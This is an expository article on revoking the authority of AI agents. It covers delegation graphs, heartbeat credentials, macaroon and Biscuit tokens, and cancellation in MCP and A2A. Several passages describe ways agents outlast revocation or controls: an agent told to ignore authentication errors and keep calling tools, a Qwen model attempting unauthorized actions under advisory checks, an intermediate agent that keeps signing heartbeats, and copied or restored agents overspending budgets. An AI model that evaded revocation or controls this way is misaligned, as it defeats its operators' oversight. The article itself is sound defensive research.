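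The original design had a flaw, which Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. In the first example, suppose the manager authorizes the clerk again at 9:32. System R kept only the earliest of several identical grants between the same two people, so it would ignore this one, and the clerk would still lose access at 9:35. But the 9:32 grant is valid on its own, because the director authorized the manager at 9:30. Fagin's version records every repeated grant, so the clerk would keep access.

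Sometimes a company wants to revoke one person's permission without revoking the permissions that person granted to others. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) added a "noncascading" revocation for this. It is useful when the controller moves to another department, because the staff they authorized probably still need their access. If the controller committed fraud, the company will probably want to cancel those grants too.

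In 2001 Hagström and colleagues classified the options along three dimensions. For a revocation of the manager's permission, they are as follows.

| Dimension | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Do people whom the manager authorized lose their permission too? | No, or yes if they depended on the manager |
| Dominance | Does the manager also lose the same permission from other grantors? | No, or yes if those grantors depend on the revoker |
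| Resilience | Can somebody simply grant the permission again? | Yes, or not until someone lifts an explicit ban |

Two possible answers on each of the three dimensions give eight kinds of revocation. *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* describes a later proposal to distinguish three levels of dominance instead of two. Resilience matters especially for agents because they can delegate automatically. If the payment agent's key leaks and the company deletes the agent's grant, another agent may issue a new one a minute later. An explicit ban would overrule the new grant.

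### Agents with more than one source of authority

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a rule for agents that several others have authorized. It represents the agents as a graph in which each link is a signed delegation. The starting points, or roots, are parties everyone already trusts, such as the manager. An agent has authority if at least one path of unrevoked links leads to it from a root.

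A revocation names one link, *e*, and the agents that lose authority are

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a root can reach in graph *G*, and the backslash means "without". The formula selects the agents that a root could reach before the company removed the link but that no root can reach afterwards. These are exactly the agents for which every path from a root used *e*.

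Suppose the manager delegates payments to the invoice agent and to a purchasing agent, which orders goods and arranges deposits. Both agents delegate to the same payment agent, which delegates to a currency agent.

| Links removed | Agents still reachable | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|---|
| Manager → invoice agent | Purchasing, payment, currency | Invoice |
| Invoice agent → payment agent | All four | None |
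| Payment agent → currency agent | Invoice, purchasing, payment | Currency |
| Invoice agent → payment agent and purchasing agent → payment agent | Invoice, purchasing | Payment, currency |

If the company removed the link from the invoice agent to the payment agent and revoked everything below that link, the payment and currency agents would both stop. The purchasing agent could then no longer pay deposits, although nobody had withdrawn its authority.

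A revocation can also stop too early. Suppose the payment agent has no other source of authority and the currency agent belongs to a foreign-exchange firm. If the company's system tracks only its own agents, it will revoke the payment agent's authority but not the currency agent's.

**Revoking two links together.** The last row of the table shows why the company can't always calculate revocations separately. If the payment agent loses its link from either the invoice agent or the purchasing agent, it still has authority through the other. Calculated separately, neither revocation takes authority from any agent, so the combined result is also that no agent loses authority. But when both links are revoked, the payment and currency agents have no path left.

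Revoking a set of links *R* from a graph *G* removes authority from the agents in reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*). Removing the links one at a time gives the same answer if the system updates its graph after each removal. But if two servers each process one revocation against the same old graph, their combined results can miss agents that should lose authority. Liu and colleagues tested almost 40,000 sets of two to four links in random graphs, and combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They chose links leading to agents with several sources, so this rate doesn't apply to revocations in general. But a company dealing with a break-in may well revoke several such links at once.

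The researchers ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then replayed 1,960 single-link withdrawals and compared simpler policies with the formula.

Revoking everything below the link gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases. It also cut off the shared agent in all 320 withdrawals chosen because that agent had another source of authority. Revoking only within one organisation was right in 49.0% of cases and missed an agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary. VERA's rule was right every time because its formula defines the right answer.

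The repeated runs behaved identically, so the results effectively come from 25 workflows, which the researchers designed. These results don't show how often companies' agents share authority like this. The researchers also extracted 47 graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications and found that 31 of the graphs had a component with more than one parent. The graphs show how work can pass between components, which may differ from who has authorized whom.

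The foreign-exchange firm may not want to rely on the company's calculation of which agents lose authority, so under VERA the company can send it a proof. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof contains a path of signed, unrevoked links from a root. For each agent that loses authority, it contains a signed list of every delegation the agent has accepted, so the company can't hide a link that should have preserved the agent's authority. A separate signed list of all the agents prevents the company from leaving one out.

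In the LangGraph tests, the checker rejected all 260 proofs that omitted a link and all 500 revocations from unauthorized signers. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds and checking the proof took just under half a second. However, the proof covers only revocations the checker has received.

### Why the system must remember who granted what

A list of current permissions isn't enough to determine which downstream agents lose authority. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that two companies can have identical permissions today and different ones after the same revocation. The smallest example has one principal and two agents.

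| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager authorizes invoice agent | Yes | Yes |
| Invoice agent authorizes payment agent | Yes | Yes |
| Manager authorizes payment agent directly | No | Yes |
| Agents that can pay today | Both | Both |
| Agents that can pay after the manager revokes the invoice agent's grant | Neither | Payment agent |

A system that records only that both agents can pay has the same information about both companies, so whatever it decides about the payment agent will be wrong for one of them.

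The number of such histories grows quickly. In a chain of *N* agents below the manager, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts that skip at least one agent. None of them changes who can reach whom today, but each could keep an agent working after a later revocation. Since each shortcut may be present or absent, at least

2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2)

different histories look the same. With ten agents, there are 45 possible shortcuts and about 35 trillion histories.

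The system can distinguish them by recording one bit for each possible link. For 1,000 agents, this record takes only about 125 kilobytes per permission, though keeping it complete is much harder than storing it.

The company also has to decide what happens to the grants an agent made if that agent loses its authority and later regains it. Suppose the manager revokes the invoice agent's grant on Monday and restores it on Tuesday. If the system kept the invoice agent's grant to the payment agent dormant, the payment agent regains its authority without anyone reconsidering whether it should. If the system deleted that grant, the invoice agent must delegate again. Deleting grants seems safer after a suspected compromise, but restoring dormant ones could save a lot of work after a mistaken revocation.

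Choi and colleagues used pairs of invented histories to test whether a language model can keep the record. The two histories in a pair had the same current permissions, but the same revocation led to opposite correct answers. A model passed only if it answered both correctly.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history. It passed none when given a 256-token extract, but the extracts for the two histories in each pair were identical, so no model could have known which answer was right. Four smaller models given such extracts each passed between zero and two of 16 pairs. Each passed 15 or 16 when the researchers also provided the correct decision from a trusted system.

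In a harder test, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and Google's Gemma 4 kept their own notes as events arrived in eight batches. The exact list of current grants always fitted within the 1,024-token limit, so lack of space does not explain their mistakes.

| Information available to the model | Pairs Qwen passed, of 96 | Pairs Gemma passed, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact list of grants | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
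| The model's own notes | 57 | 61 |

Good notes didn't guarantee correct answers either. In the tests about expired grants, ordinary software could answer four questions correctly from Gemma's notes in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma itself passed only 15 of those 30.

A final experiment compared advisory and enforced authorization checks, with 128 runs of each. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each set. All eight took effect when the check was advisory, and none did when a gateway enforced it. These tests were small and used artificial histories, but they support keeping the record of grants outside the model and having the tool gateway check it before each call.

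### Whether to revoke everything below

The case for revoking everything is clearest in an emergency. If a thief has stolen the invoice agent's key, the manager can trace where that agent's authority went and stop every agent below it, without first finding out who else has authorized them. This also stops legitimate work, including the purchasing agent's deposits.

Preserving independent authority avoids this disruption but depends on accurate records. The payment agent wrongly stops if the graph is missing its link from the purchasing agent, and wrongly continues if that link ended last month but is still in the graph. An agent that received a copy of someone else's token may not be in the graph.

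An independent source of authority also doesn't make an agent safe. Before the revocation, the invoice agent may have given the payment agent false bank details. The payment agent could then use the purchasing agent's still-valid delegation to send money to the thief.

Griffiths and Wade recognized a version of this problem. Suppose the director authorizes the manager specifically so that the manager can authorize a clerk. The controller then authorizes the manager too, before the manager authorizes the clerk. If the director later revokes the first grant, the clerk keeps access because the controller's grant is still in force. The director may not know about the controller's grant, and so may be unable to predict whether the clerk will lose access.

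The proposed solution was to let users label grants. If the director and the manager both labelled their grants "supplier update", revoking the director's grant would also end the clerk's access, even though the manager still had permission from the controller. The clerk would keep access only if the manager had also received a grant with the same label from an independent source.

The company could do something similar for each request by requiring the payment agent to identify the chain of delegations behind it. After the manager revokes the invoice agent, the payment service would refuse payments requested through the invoice agent but still accept deposits requested through the purchasing agent. For shared agents, this seems better than keeping or revoking all of their authority. But the payment service must verify the chain, or the payment agent could attribute a forged invoice to the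 purchasing agent. VERA's formula doesn't cover this arrangement because it determines whether an agent has any remaining authority, not which requests that authority supports.

In an emergency, the company could combine the policies by suspending everything below the invoice agent at once, then restoring the agents whose independent authority it has confirmed. The calculation takes milliseconds, so the length of the interruption would depend mostly on how quickly staff could check the records and look for signs of tampering.

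### When two grants are both required

VERA's rule also assumes that one surviving source of authority is enough. Suppose the company lets the payment agent send more than $100,000 only while both the manager and the controller authorize it. If either withdraws, the agent must lose that permission, but VERA's rule would let the agent keep it because one source remains. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that joint authority needs a different rule.

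One such formula would require at least *k* surviving sources. For an agent with three sources, the result depends on *k* as follows.

| Sources remaining | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Keeps authority | Keeps authority | Keeps authority |
| Two | Keeps authority | Keeps authority | Loses authority |
| One | Keeps authority | Loses authority | Loses authority |

When *k* is 2, the company again has to calculate the combined effect of simultaneous revocations, because the agent keeps its authority if it loses any one source but not if it loses two. The company also has to count the people who gave approval, not just the links. If the manager authorizes both the invoice agent and the purchasing agent, and each authorizes the payment agent, the payment agent has two incoming links but only one person has approved anything.

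System R already had a form of joint authority. To read a "view", a virtual table combining data from several others, the user who created it needed permission to read every underlying table. A manager who combined the supplier table with a table of bank details would lose the right to read the view after losing access to either table. A company whose agents need both kinds of rule would have to record whether each permission's sources are alternatives or joint requirements.

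### When the problem starts further down

Revocation normally moves down a chain, from the agent that gave authority to those that received it. But a compromised agent at the bottom can mislead the agents above it, because they use its results. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes rules that restrict agents both up and down the chain without revoking their credentials.

Each request in their model belongs to a particular delegation path and a particular piece of work, called a branch. The agent can do only what passes three tests:

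allowed now = delegated authority ∩ what the branch's mode allows ∩ what current security reports allow.

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets, so a good security report can never give an agent more authority than it originally received. A branch can be in normal mode, restricted mode or "jail", where it might be able to read approved diagnostic files but not to write, publish or delegate.

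Suppose the payment agent may read invoices and make payments on behalf of the invoice agent. Under one possible policy, the rules would work like this:

| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| A monitor reports a problem with the invoice agent | The payment agent can read but not pay |
| The invoice agent's security report is missing or out of date | The payment agent can't pay |
| The payment agent opens a malicious file | Payments stop on this branch, and the invoice agent's work on it needs reassessment |
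| A monitor reports a problem with an agent outside the path | Nothing changes |

Restricting only the affected branch seems right. If one bad result restricted everything the invoice agent did, an attacker could stop all of the company's payments by sending one malicious file. An attacker could still interrupt many invoices by sending many such files, so the company would need a quick way to clear false alarms.

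The company would have to define its branches carefully. If the reading agent opens a forged invoice, the false bank details pass up to the invoice agent and then down to the payment agent. The reading agent is not on the payment agent's delegation path, so a rule that followed only that path could miss the danger. Treating all work on the same invoice as one branch would solve this if the system reliably recorded which invoice each request concerned.

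Khan and Syed give a specification and worked examples but no measurements. Their rules depend on something else to detect the problem and apply only to later requests.

### Copied and restored agents

Revocation becomes harder to track when an agent can copy itself, produce a modified successor or return to an earlier version. Suppose the payment agent has spent $15,000 of its $20,000 budget. If the company restores a backup that predates the first payment and includes the budget, the agent can spend the full $20,000 again. Copies that each inherit the remaining $5,000 can together exceed the budget, and so can helpers with separate limits. Restoring a backup could also bring back a grant that the manager has revoked.

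Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, prevent this by keeping the authority in a ledger outside the agent. Each version of the agent gets a new identity, even if its code is identical to an earlier version's. The ledger records the version's single parent, all its earlier ancestors and its share of the budget, and a gateway checks these records before every protected action. The main rules are:

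- **Copying:** the copies divide whatever the original had left, and the original stops.
- **Replacement:** the ledger ends the old version's authority and starts the new one's in a single step, so the two can't both act.
- **Restoring:** an old version returns as a new one, which needs fresh approval and can receive no more than the current version has left.
- **Revocation:** if the manager revokes an ancestor, the gateway refuses every version that descends from it. This includes a copy that was offline at the time, because the gateway checks its ancestry when it next tries to act.

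The rule is to revoke the authority of every agent below the revoked one. A descendant can continue only if someone outside the revoked agent's control issues it an independent new grant. That grant gets its own record, so relabeling the old authority isn't enough. The company also can't issue the grant while another version of the agent is still active.

Zhu and Wang prove these properties assuming that the ledger is trustworthy and every protected action passes through the gateway. They wrote 32 test cases, of which 14 should succeed and 18 should fail. Their prototype got all 32 right, while a simple rule that revokes delegation links got 23 right. That rule missed cases such as copied budgets, restored versions, and old and new versions running at once. A rule that checked each new version separately against a fixed limit got 29 right.

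The simpler rules were simulations rather than existing products, and the researchers who designed the prototype wrote the cases themselves. They also tested the prototype with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a public system in which coding agents modify their own code. They used that system's editing tool to change one agent, then started the new version. The gateway accepted an action from the new version and refused one from the old.

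Because each version has only one parent, the design can't represent a payment agent that draws authority from both the invoice agent and the purchasing agent. VERA can represent both sources, but its formula doesn't account for budgets or backups. A company that copies and restores shared agents would need to combine the two approaches and decide how to divide a budget that came from more than one source.

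## Ending authority when the network is down

Suppose the connection between the payment service and the authorization server fails just as the manager revokes the invoice agent's grant. Pushed events and status lists can't reach the payment service. It can still check a token's signature and expiry time, but the revocation has changed neither. If agents have narrowed tokens themselves, the issuer also may not know that those tokens exist.

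### Narrowing a token without the issuer

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a token that any holder can restrict but nobody can widen. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. In this design the payment service issues its own tokens from a secret root key, and each restriction adds a link to a chain:

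```
s0 = HMAC(root key, token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 5000")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 12:30")
```

The invoice agent receives the token number and s0. It adds the $5,000 limit, computes s1, and gives the payment agent the token number, the limit and s1. The payment agent can add a time limit in the same way. It can't remove the $5,000 limit, because that would require s0, which it can't compute from s1. To check a request, the payment service recomputes the whole chain from the root key and compares the last code with the one it received.

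Only a service with the root key can check a macaroon. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can check the token. The authorization server signs a first block that lists the agent's rights. Each block includes the public key for verifying the next block, and the token carries the private key that matches the public key in the last block. To narrow the token, the invoice agent signs a new block of restrictions with that private key, replaces the key with a new one-time key, and passes the token on. It can also seal the token so that nobody can add more blocks. If the payment agent adds a block to claim the right to pay new suppliers, the payment service ignores the claim, because by default it accepts rights only from the first block.

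Agent developers have started to use these formats. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes CAPMAS, a system that chooses an agent's scope based on the meaning of its task and then issues narrowing macaroons.

### Copies that nobody recorded

If the manager later asks which agents can pay, the issuer can list the tokens it created but not the copies made from them. The company could require agents to log each copy, but a hijacked agent could skip that step.

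An expiry time is the simplest protection. Every copy of a token inherits it, and no holder can remove it. However, companies sometimes leave it out. *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), by the cloud hosting company Fly.io, explains that the company removes the expiry time when it converts a user's token into one for use by running software, since such software usually needs access indefinitely. Fly.io can restrict the new token to one machine, which makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere, but it must revoke the token to end its use on that machine.

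**Revocation identifiers.** Fly.io revokes a macaroon by putting the random number at its start on a blocklist. Every copy has the same number, so this also revokes copies Fly.io has never seen. But Fly.io can't revoke the payment agent's copy alone, because the invoice agent's token starts with the same number.

Biscuit allows finer control because each block's signature is also that block's revocation identifier. For example, the authorization server might write block 0, the invoice agent might add block 1 for the payment agent, and the payment agent might add block 2 for the currency agent.

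| Identifier on the blocklist | Agents whose tokens stop working |
|---|---|
| Block 0 | Invoice, payment and currency |
| Block 1 | Payment and currency |
| Block 2 | Currency |

The company can use the lower rows only if it knows the identifiers. If a hijacked invoice agent has secretly made another copy, revoking block 1 won't affect that copy. Revoking block 0 will stop it, but will also stop the legitimate agents.

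UCAN, another format for signed delegation chains, lets each agent that delegated authority revoke its own link. Nobody can cancel a revocation, so someone who revokes a link by mistake has to issue a new delegation. This permanence also lets services store revocations and pass them to one another in any order, which helps on an unreliable network, but a service that is completely cut off still receives no new revocations. According to the Biscuit library's documentation, revocation needs records outside the token.

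Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation deals with unknown copies more directly by letting a macaroon require a recent proof from another service. For example, the payment service could require a proof from the company's approval server that is less than 30 seconds old. The payment agent fetches the proof and attaches it to its request, and the payment service can verify it without contacting the approval server. When the manager revokes the grant, the approval server stops issuing proofs, so all copies stop working within about 30 seconds, including any that nobody recorded.

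The condition must be in the token before agents copy it, because adding it later doesn't affect existing copies. Each agent must also stay in contact with the approval server. Birgisson and colleagues reduce this burden by letting one proof cover many tokens with the same condition. In their example, a browser that holds hundreds of macaroons for images needs only one short-lived proof for all of them.

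### How heartbeat credentials work

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, makes the parent agent the source of the fresh proof. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, calls an agent that keeps its access after its parent has been shut down a "zombie". The scheme applies the idea behind leases, in which authority lapses unless someone renews it, to signed credentials. For the payment agent it would work as follows:

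1. The invoice agent creates a signing key for the payment agent and a credential tied to the invoice agent's own heartbeat key. The payment service stores the public half of that heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the invoice agent signs a short statement containing the number of the current ten-second interval. It sends this heartbeat to all its child agents.
3. When the payment agent makes a request, the payment service sends it a random number. The payment agent signs that number together with a recent heartbeat and returns both.
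4. The payment service checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock, verifies the parent's signature with the stored key, confirms that the credential belongs to that parent, and verifies the payment agent's signature.

If the manager shuts down the invoice agent, the heartbeats stop, so nobody has to send a revocation to the payment agent or the payment service. The payment service will refuse the request unless it stored the heartbeat key before the network failed.

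### Deriving the 41-second bound

Take Deochake's recommended interval of 10 seconds, a maximum heartbeat age of 30 seconds and a clock error of at most 1 second. Both sides number the intervals by dividing the time by ten seconds and rounding down. The payment service accepts a heartbeat if

current interval − heartbeat's interval ≤ 30 ÷ 10 = 3.

Suppose the invoice agent signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00 and the manager shuts it down immediately afterwards.

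| Time on the payment service's clock | Intervals since the heartbeat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:09 | 0 | Accepted |
| 12:00:39 | 3 | Accepted |
| 12:00:40 | 4 | Refused |

The heartbeat lasts 40 seconds instead of 30 because the service counts whole intervals. If the service's clock runs one second slow, it accepts the heartbeat for one more second. The worst case is therefore

maximum age + interval + clock error = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

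If the manager had waited until 12:00:09 to shut down the invoice agent, the agent's last heartbeat would still have expired at 12:00:40, 31 seconds later. A payment agent with the latest heartbeat therefore keeps its access for 30 to 40 seconds after the shutdown, plus any clock error.

Clock error matters more in a long outage because the service can't correct its clock over the network. Deochake gives a typical drift of 1.7 seconds a day, or about 12 seconds over a week without correction. A slow clock would make the service accept heartbeats for that much too long, while a fast one would make it refuse valid heartbeats too early.

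Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement over OAuth by comparing a 40-second bound with a one-hour token. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold (300 ÷ 40). Tokens that lasted 40 seconds would give the same bound, but the authorization server would have to issue at least 25 renewals a second for 1,000 agents. With heartbeats, the parent signs one statement every ten seconds for all its children, and the authorization server can be offline.

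While the network is working, checking every request with the authorization server ends access sooner than heartbeats do. Heartbeats are most useful when a service can't reach the source of its revocation notices.

### Tests with working agents

Deochake tested the scheme on software tasks, such as reviewing code and querying a database, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Five worker agents called tools continuously while Deochake shut down the agent that coordinated them.

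| Credential | Tool calls after the shutdown | Period |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour OAuth token | 175 | 44.7 seconds, when the measurement ended |
| Heartbeat credential | 48 | 11.9 seconds, then none |

The workers made about four calls a second in both cases. The OAuth tokens had almost an hour left, enough for about 14,000 calls at that rate. The heartbeat settings in this test let workers continue for at most 20 seconds after a shutdown. The recommended settings allow up to 41 seconds, enough for about 160 calls, so a limit on the number of calls would still be useful for payments.

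In another test, Deochake told an agent to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. With only guardrails (filters on what the model reads and writes), the agent made 20 successful calls after the revocation. With heartbeats, the agent still followed the instruction and tried ten calls after its last heartbeat had expired, but all ten failed because the model couldn't produce a valid heartbeat.

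The checks added only 0.71% to the total running time across five tasks, because the language model took far longer than the signatures. These tests ran on one workstation in a controlled environment. Deochake simulated slow and unreliable networks but did not test the scheme across real data centres.

### When an agent in the middle keeps signing

Suppose the manager shuts down the invoice agent at noon. The payment agent's own requests fail by 12:00:41. But the payment agent is also the currency agent's parent, and it can still sign the heartbeats the currency agent relies on, because signing requires only its own heartbeat key and the time. Under Deochake's published algorithm, a service checking the currency agent's request looks only at the heartbeat from that agent's immediate parent. If the payment agent keeps signing, the currency agent can keep converting money indefinitely.

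This contradicts Deochake's claim that every agent below the one that stops will lose access within the bound. The proof considers only one parent and its child, so it doesn't cover a middle agent that keeps signing. Zhu and Wang credit the scheme with cascading revocation under its timing and key assumptions, but under the published check, revocation cascades only if every middle agent also stops signing.

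A well-behaved payment agent could stop sending heartbeats once it no longer received fresh ones itself, but the delays would still add up. It might stop signing 41 seconds after the shutdown, and its last heartbeat could let the currency agent keep acting for another 41, or 82 seconds in total. An agent one level further down could continue for about two minutes.

Deochake tested a larger hierarchy, with one root agent, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root was killed, all 48 agents below it lost access within the 20-second bound. The slowest coordinator and the slowest worker each took 16.0 seconds, and the slowest sub-worker took 15.4. If each level had waited for the one above it to expire, the sub-workers would have taken longer. The test must have either stopped the middle agents' heartbeats at the same time or checked more than the published algorithm does.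 Deochake also writes that the number of signatures to verify grows with the depth of the hierarchy. That would be consistent with checking the whole chain, but the published algorithm doesn't include this step. The result doesn't show what would happen if a coordinator deliberately kept signing.

The remedy is to require a fresh heartbeat from every agent above the one making the request, so that every level would stop within the same 41 seconds. The currency agent would attach heartbeats from both the payment agent and the invoice agent, and its credential would have to identify both. Each extra heartbeat is 168 bytes, and Deochake's faster implementation took about 0.08 milliseconds to verify one.

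If the network failure cuts the manager off from the invoice agent, the manager can't shut the agent down, and the agent will keep sending heartbeats to its children. The company should therefore send the top heartbeat from a server that the manager can switch off directly, and require that server's heartbeat in every request.

### Stolen keys and single agents

Anyone who steals the invoice agent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats after the real agent has stopped. To prevent this, the payment service would have to delete the stored public key, but it can't receive that instruction while offline. Deochake acknowledges this limit and recommends keeping the key in secure hardware. But in the published design, software calculates an agent's heartbeat key from its identity key. Anyone who steals the identity key of an agent with children can calculate the heartbeat key too, so the hardware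 has to protect both.

Stealing the payment agent's key is less serious if the agent has no children. In Deochake's test, a thief with a child's key and a stored heartbeat could act as that child while the parent was running. Revoking the parent ended the thief's access after 13.2 seconds, but it also ended the real child's access.

The manager may prefer to stop only the payment agent and let the invoice agent's other helpers continue. Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to the revoked child. This is weak protection, because a heartbeat doesn't identify the child it is for. The payment agent could get the same heartbeat from the reading agent, or copy it from network traffic, and attach it to a request signed with its own key. Including the child's name in each heartbeat would prevent this, but the parent would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for every child.

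### When a fault looks like a revocation

Heartbeats stop if the manager shuts down the invoice agent or if a cable fails. The payment service can't distinguish between the two, so it refuses the payment agent in both cases. An attacker who can block the heartbeats can therefore stop legitimate payments without stealing anything.

Occasional lost messages cause little trouble. Deochake simulated 100 agents over 100 intervals with the recommended settings and measured how often the service wrongly refused a request.

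| Heartbeats lost | Requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.15% |
| 30% | 1.24% |

An agent that already has a heartbeat must miss four in a row before the service refuses it. At 10% loss, the chance of missing four in a row is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, well below the simulated 0.15%. If the agents started without a heartbeat, some would be refused because they missed the first one, which would roughly account for the difference.

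The simulation treats each lost heartbeat as independent, but a broken connection stops every heartbeat at once. All the agents behind it then lose access within about 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. Sending heartbeats by two routes helps only if the same fault doesn't break both. Deochake also simulated agents forwarding heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of agents never received any, but there were no false refusals when each forwarded them to five.

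The parent can also send heartbeats for future intervals. Sending them for three more intervals cut false refusals at 10% loss from 0.15% to 0.01%. Deochake says this doesn't weaken safety, since services can replace the parent's heartbeat key after a revocation. But a service that is offline can't receive the replacement, so the payment agent could use the stored heartbeats after the invoice agent stopped. This would extend the worst case from 41 seconds to 71.

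### Whether to refuse by default

Fly.io faces the same choice when its services lose contact with the central database of revocations. The services answer over 98% of token checks from stored results and regularly query the database for new revocations. If they lose contact for too long, they delete all the stored results and have to check every token with the database. Those checks can't succeed while the database is unreachable.

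By default, Legant, a small open-source project, lets a service keep accepting tokens until they expire if the revocation feed is out of date or unreachable. A developer can instead configure the service to refuse tokens after a set time without contact, such as 30 seconds.

The company could use both settings for its invoice agents. The reading agent could continue until its token expires, if the company accepts a short period of extra access to invoices. The payment service should refuse new payments as soon as heartbeats become too old. A ten-minute outage would then delay a month-end batch by about ten minutes, whereas a hijacked agent could send money that the company never recovers. If an outage lasted days, staff could make urgent payments through the bank.

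Deochake argues that refusal is the right default when a rogue agent could cause irreversible harm. But refusal can also cause irreversible harm, because ending an agent's authority leaves the equipment in whatever state the last command put it in. Suppose an agent controlling a cold store's cooling switches a compressor off for a defrosting cycle. If its authority lapses before it switches the compressor back on, refusing its next command could spoil everything in the store.

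Such equipment needs a safe state that doesn't depend on the agent. A simple local controller could take over when the heartbeats stop and keep the temperature within fixed limits. The agent could no longer change those limits or start another defrosting cycle. Letting the agent keep a few emergency commands is riskier, because a hijacked agent could use them too. Someone who understands the equipment has to choose the fallback, because closing a valve may be safe on a fuel line but dangerous on a cooling line. If no automatic fallback is safe, the operator needs a person on site who can take control before the agent's authority runs out.

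## Stopping work that has already been set in motion

At 11:55 the payment agent schedules a $4,800 payment to the furniture supplier for 14:00. The payment service checks the agent's token, accepts the payment and stores it. At noon the manager discovers that the invoice is a forgery and revokes the token, and within seconds every gateway rejects the agent's calls. At 14:00 the payment service's own scheduler sends the money to the thief, because the service checked the token only at 11:55. Even a revocation that passes all of Liu and colleagues' stages could fail to stop this payment, since no new call goes through a gateway.

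### What can outlive a revoked token

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses "carrier" to mean anything that can preserve, pass on or use authority. The manager's agents could leave many carriers behind at noon.

| Carrier | Example | What can happen after noon |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | An instruction to pay an invoice waits in a queue | Another program picks it up and pays |
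| Timer | The payment service holds a payment until 14:00 | The scheduler sends it |
| Callback | The bank will notify the agents' software when an account check finishes | The notice triggers a payment |
| Reservation | The payment service has set aside $4,800 | A worker program turns the reservation into a payment |
| Retry | A payment failed at 11:59 because the bank was busy | The software tries again at 12:04 |
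| Derived credential | The currency agent has exchanged the payment agent's token for its own | The new token works until it expires |
| Prepared transaction | The bank has checked a transfer and awaits a final instruction | The final step may not check the token again |

The manager might look for three signs that the agent has stopped. A cancelled task shows that the system running it received the cancellation request or changed the task's status, but work that the task started elsewhere can continue. The end of the agent's process shows that one program has stopped, but its messages and timers may be on other machines. Revoking a token stops services from accepting that token once the revocation reaches them, but may not affect tokens derived from it or jobs that a service has already accepted.

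In Zhu and Wang's opening example, an operator gets a successful reply to a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the local process end. Even together, these signs don't establish that the work has stopped, because a queue accepted a message before the shutdown and a remote worker can still use that message to turn a reservation into a real effect.

### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool server can answer a long request with a task, which the agent's software checks on later. According to the protocol's *Tasks* extension page, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel a task but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed if the work finishes before the server stops it.

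The experimental version of tasks from Model Context Protocol (2025) required a server to mark a task as cancelled before replying, and to keep that status even if the work finished. A payment could therefore go through even though its task was marked "cancelled". The newer rule is better because the final status can show that the payment happened. However, the agent's software may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, and need not check the status again. For payments, it should keep the record and continue checking.

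In the Model Context Protocol, closing the connection counts as cancelling an ordinary HTTP request. The server should then stop "as soon as practical", and the protocol's *Streamable HTTP* forbids it to send anything more about the request. A server may ignore the cancellation if it can't cancel the request. The protocol also recommends that software cancel any request that times out. A payment agent whose request times out therefore gets no reply telling it whether the money went out, and has to find out some other way before it tries again.

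A2A offers no firmer guarantee. An agent that receives a cancellation tries to stop the task, "but success is not guaranteed", as quoted in *Airlock* (2026). The agent can return an error if the task can't be canceled in its current state. A2A also has no command to cancel everything, so an operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, which covers one implementation of A2A, warns that a "canceled" status acknowledges the caller's intention but doesn't prove that a worker has stopped.

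The caller may have no way to check for itself whether the work has stopped. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes cooperation between agents without access to one another's internal state, memory or tools. If the currency agent belongs to a foreign-exchange firm, the company may see a cancelled task but not the firm's queue of pending conversions.

These rules are reasonable for protocols that connect many kinds of systems, because no protocol can make a bank recall a transfer. However, a cancellation reply does not prove that nothing more will happen.

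### Testing the stop controls in agent software

Zhu and Wang cite an empirical study of this problem by Khan (2026). *Stop Means Stop* tested six open-source agent frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan wrote small programs that used no language model, so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. A tool in each program logged when its effect happened. Before each test, Khan defined what would count as a failure, such as an effect that happened after the framework had reported a cancellation.

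| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancel a run while a tool works on a separate thread | The effect landed afterwards in all five Python frameworks |
| Cancel a run while an interruptible tool works | The tool stopped in the three Python frameworks tested, but its effect still landed in LangGraph.js |
| Let a deadline pass during a tool call | The effect landed after the reported timeout in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and Microsoft Agent Framework |
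| Pause for approval while another action runs in the same step | The other action went ahead in all five frameworks that can ask before acting |
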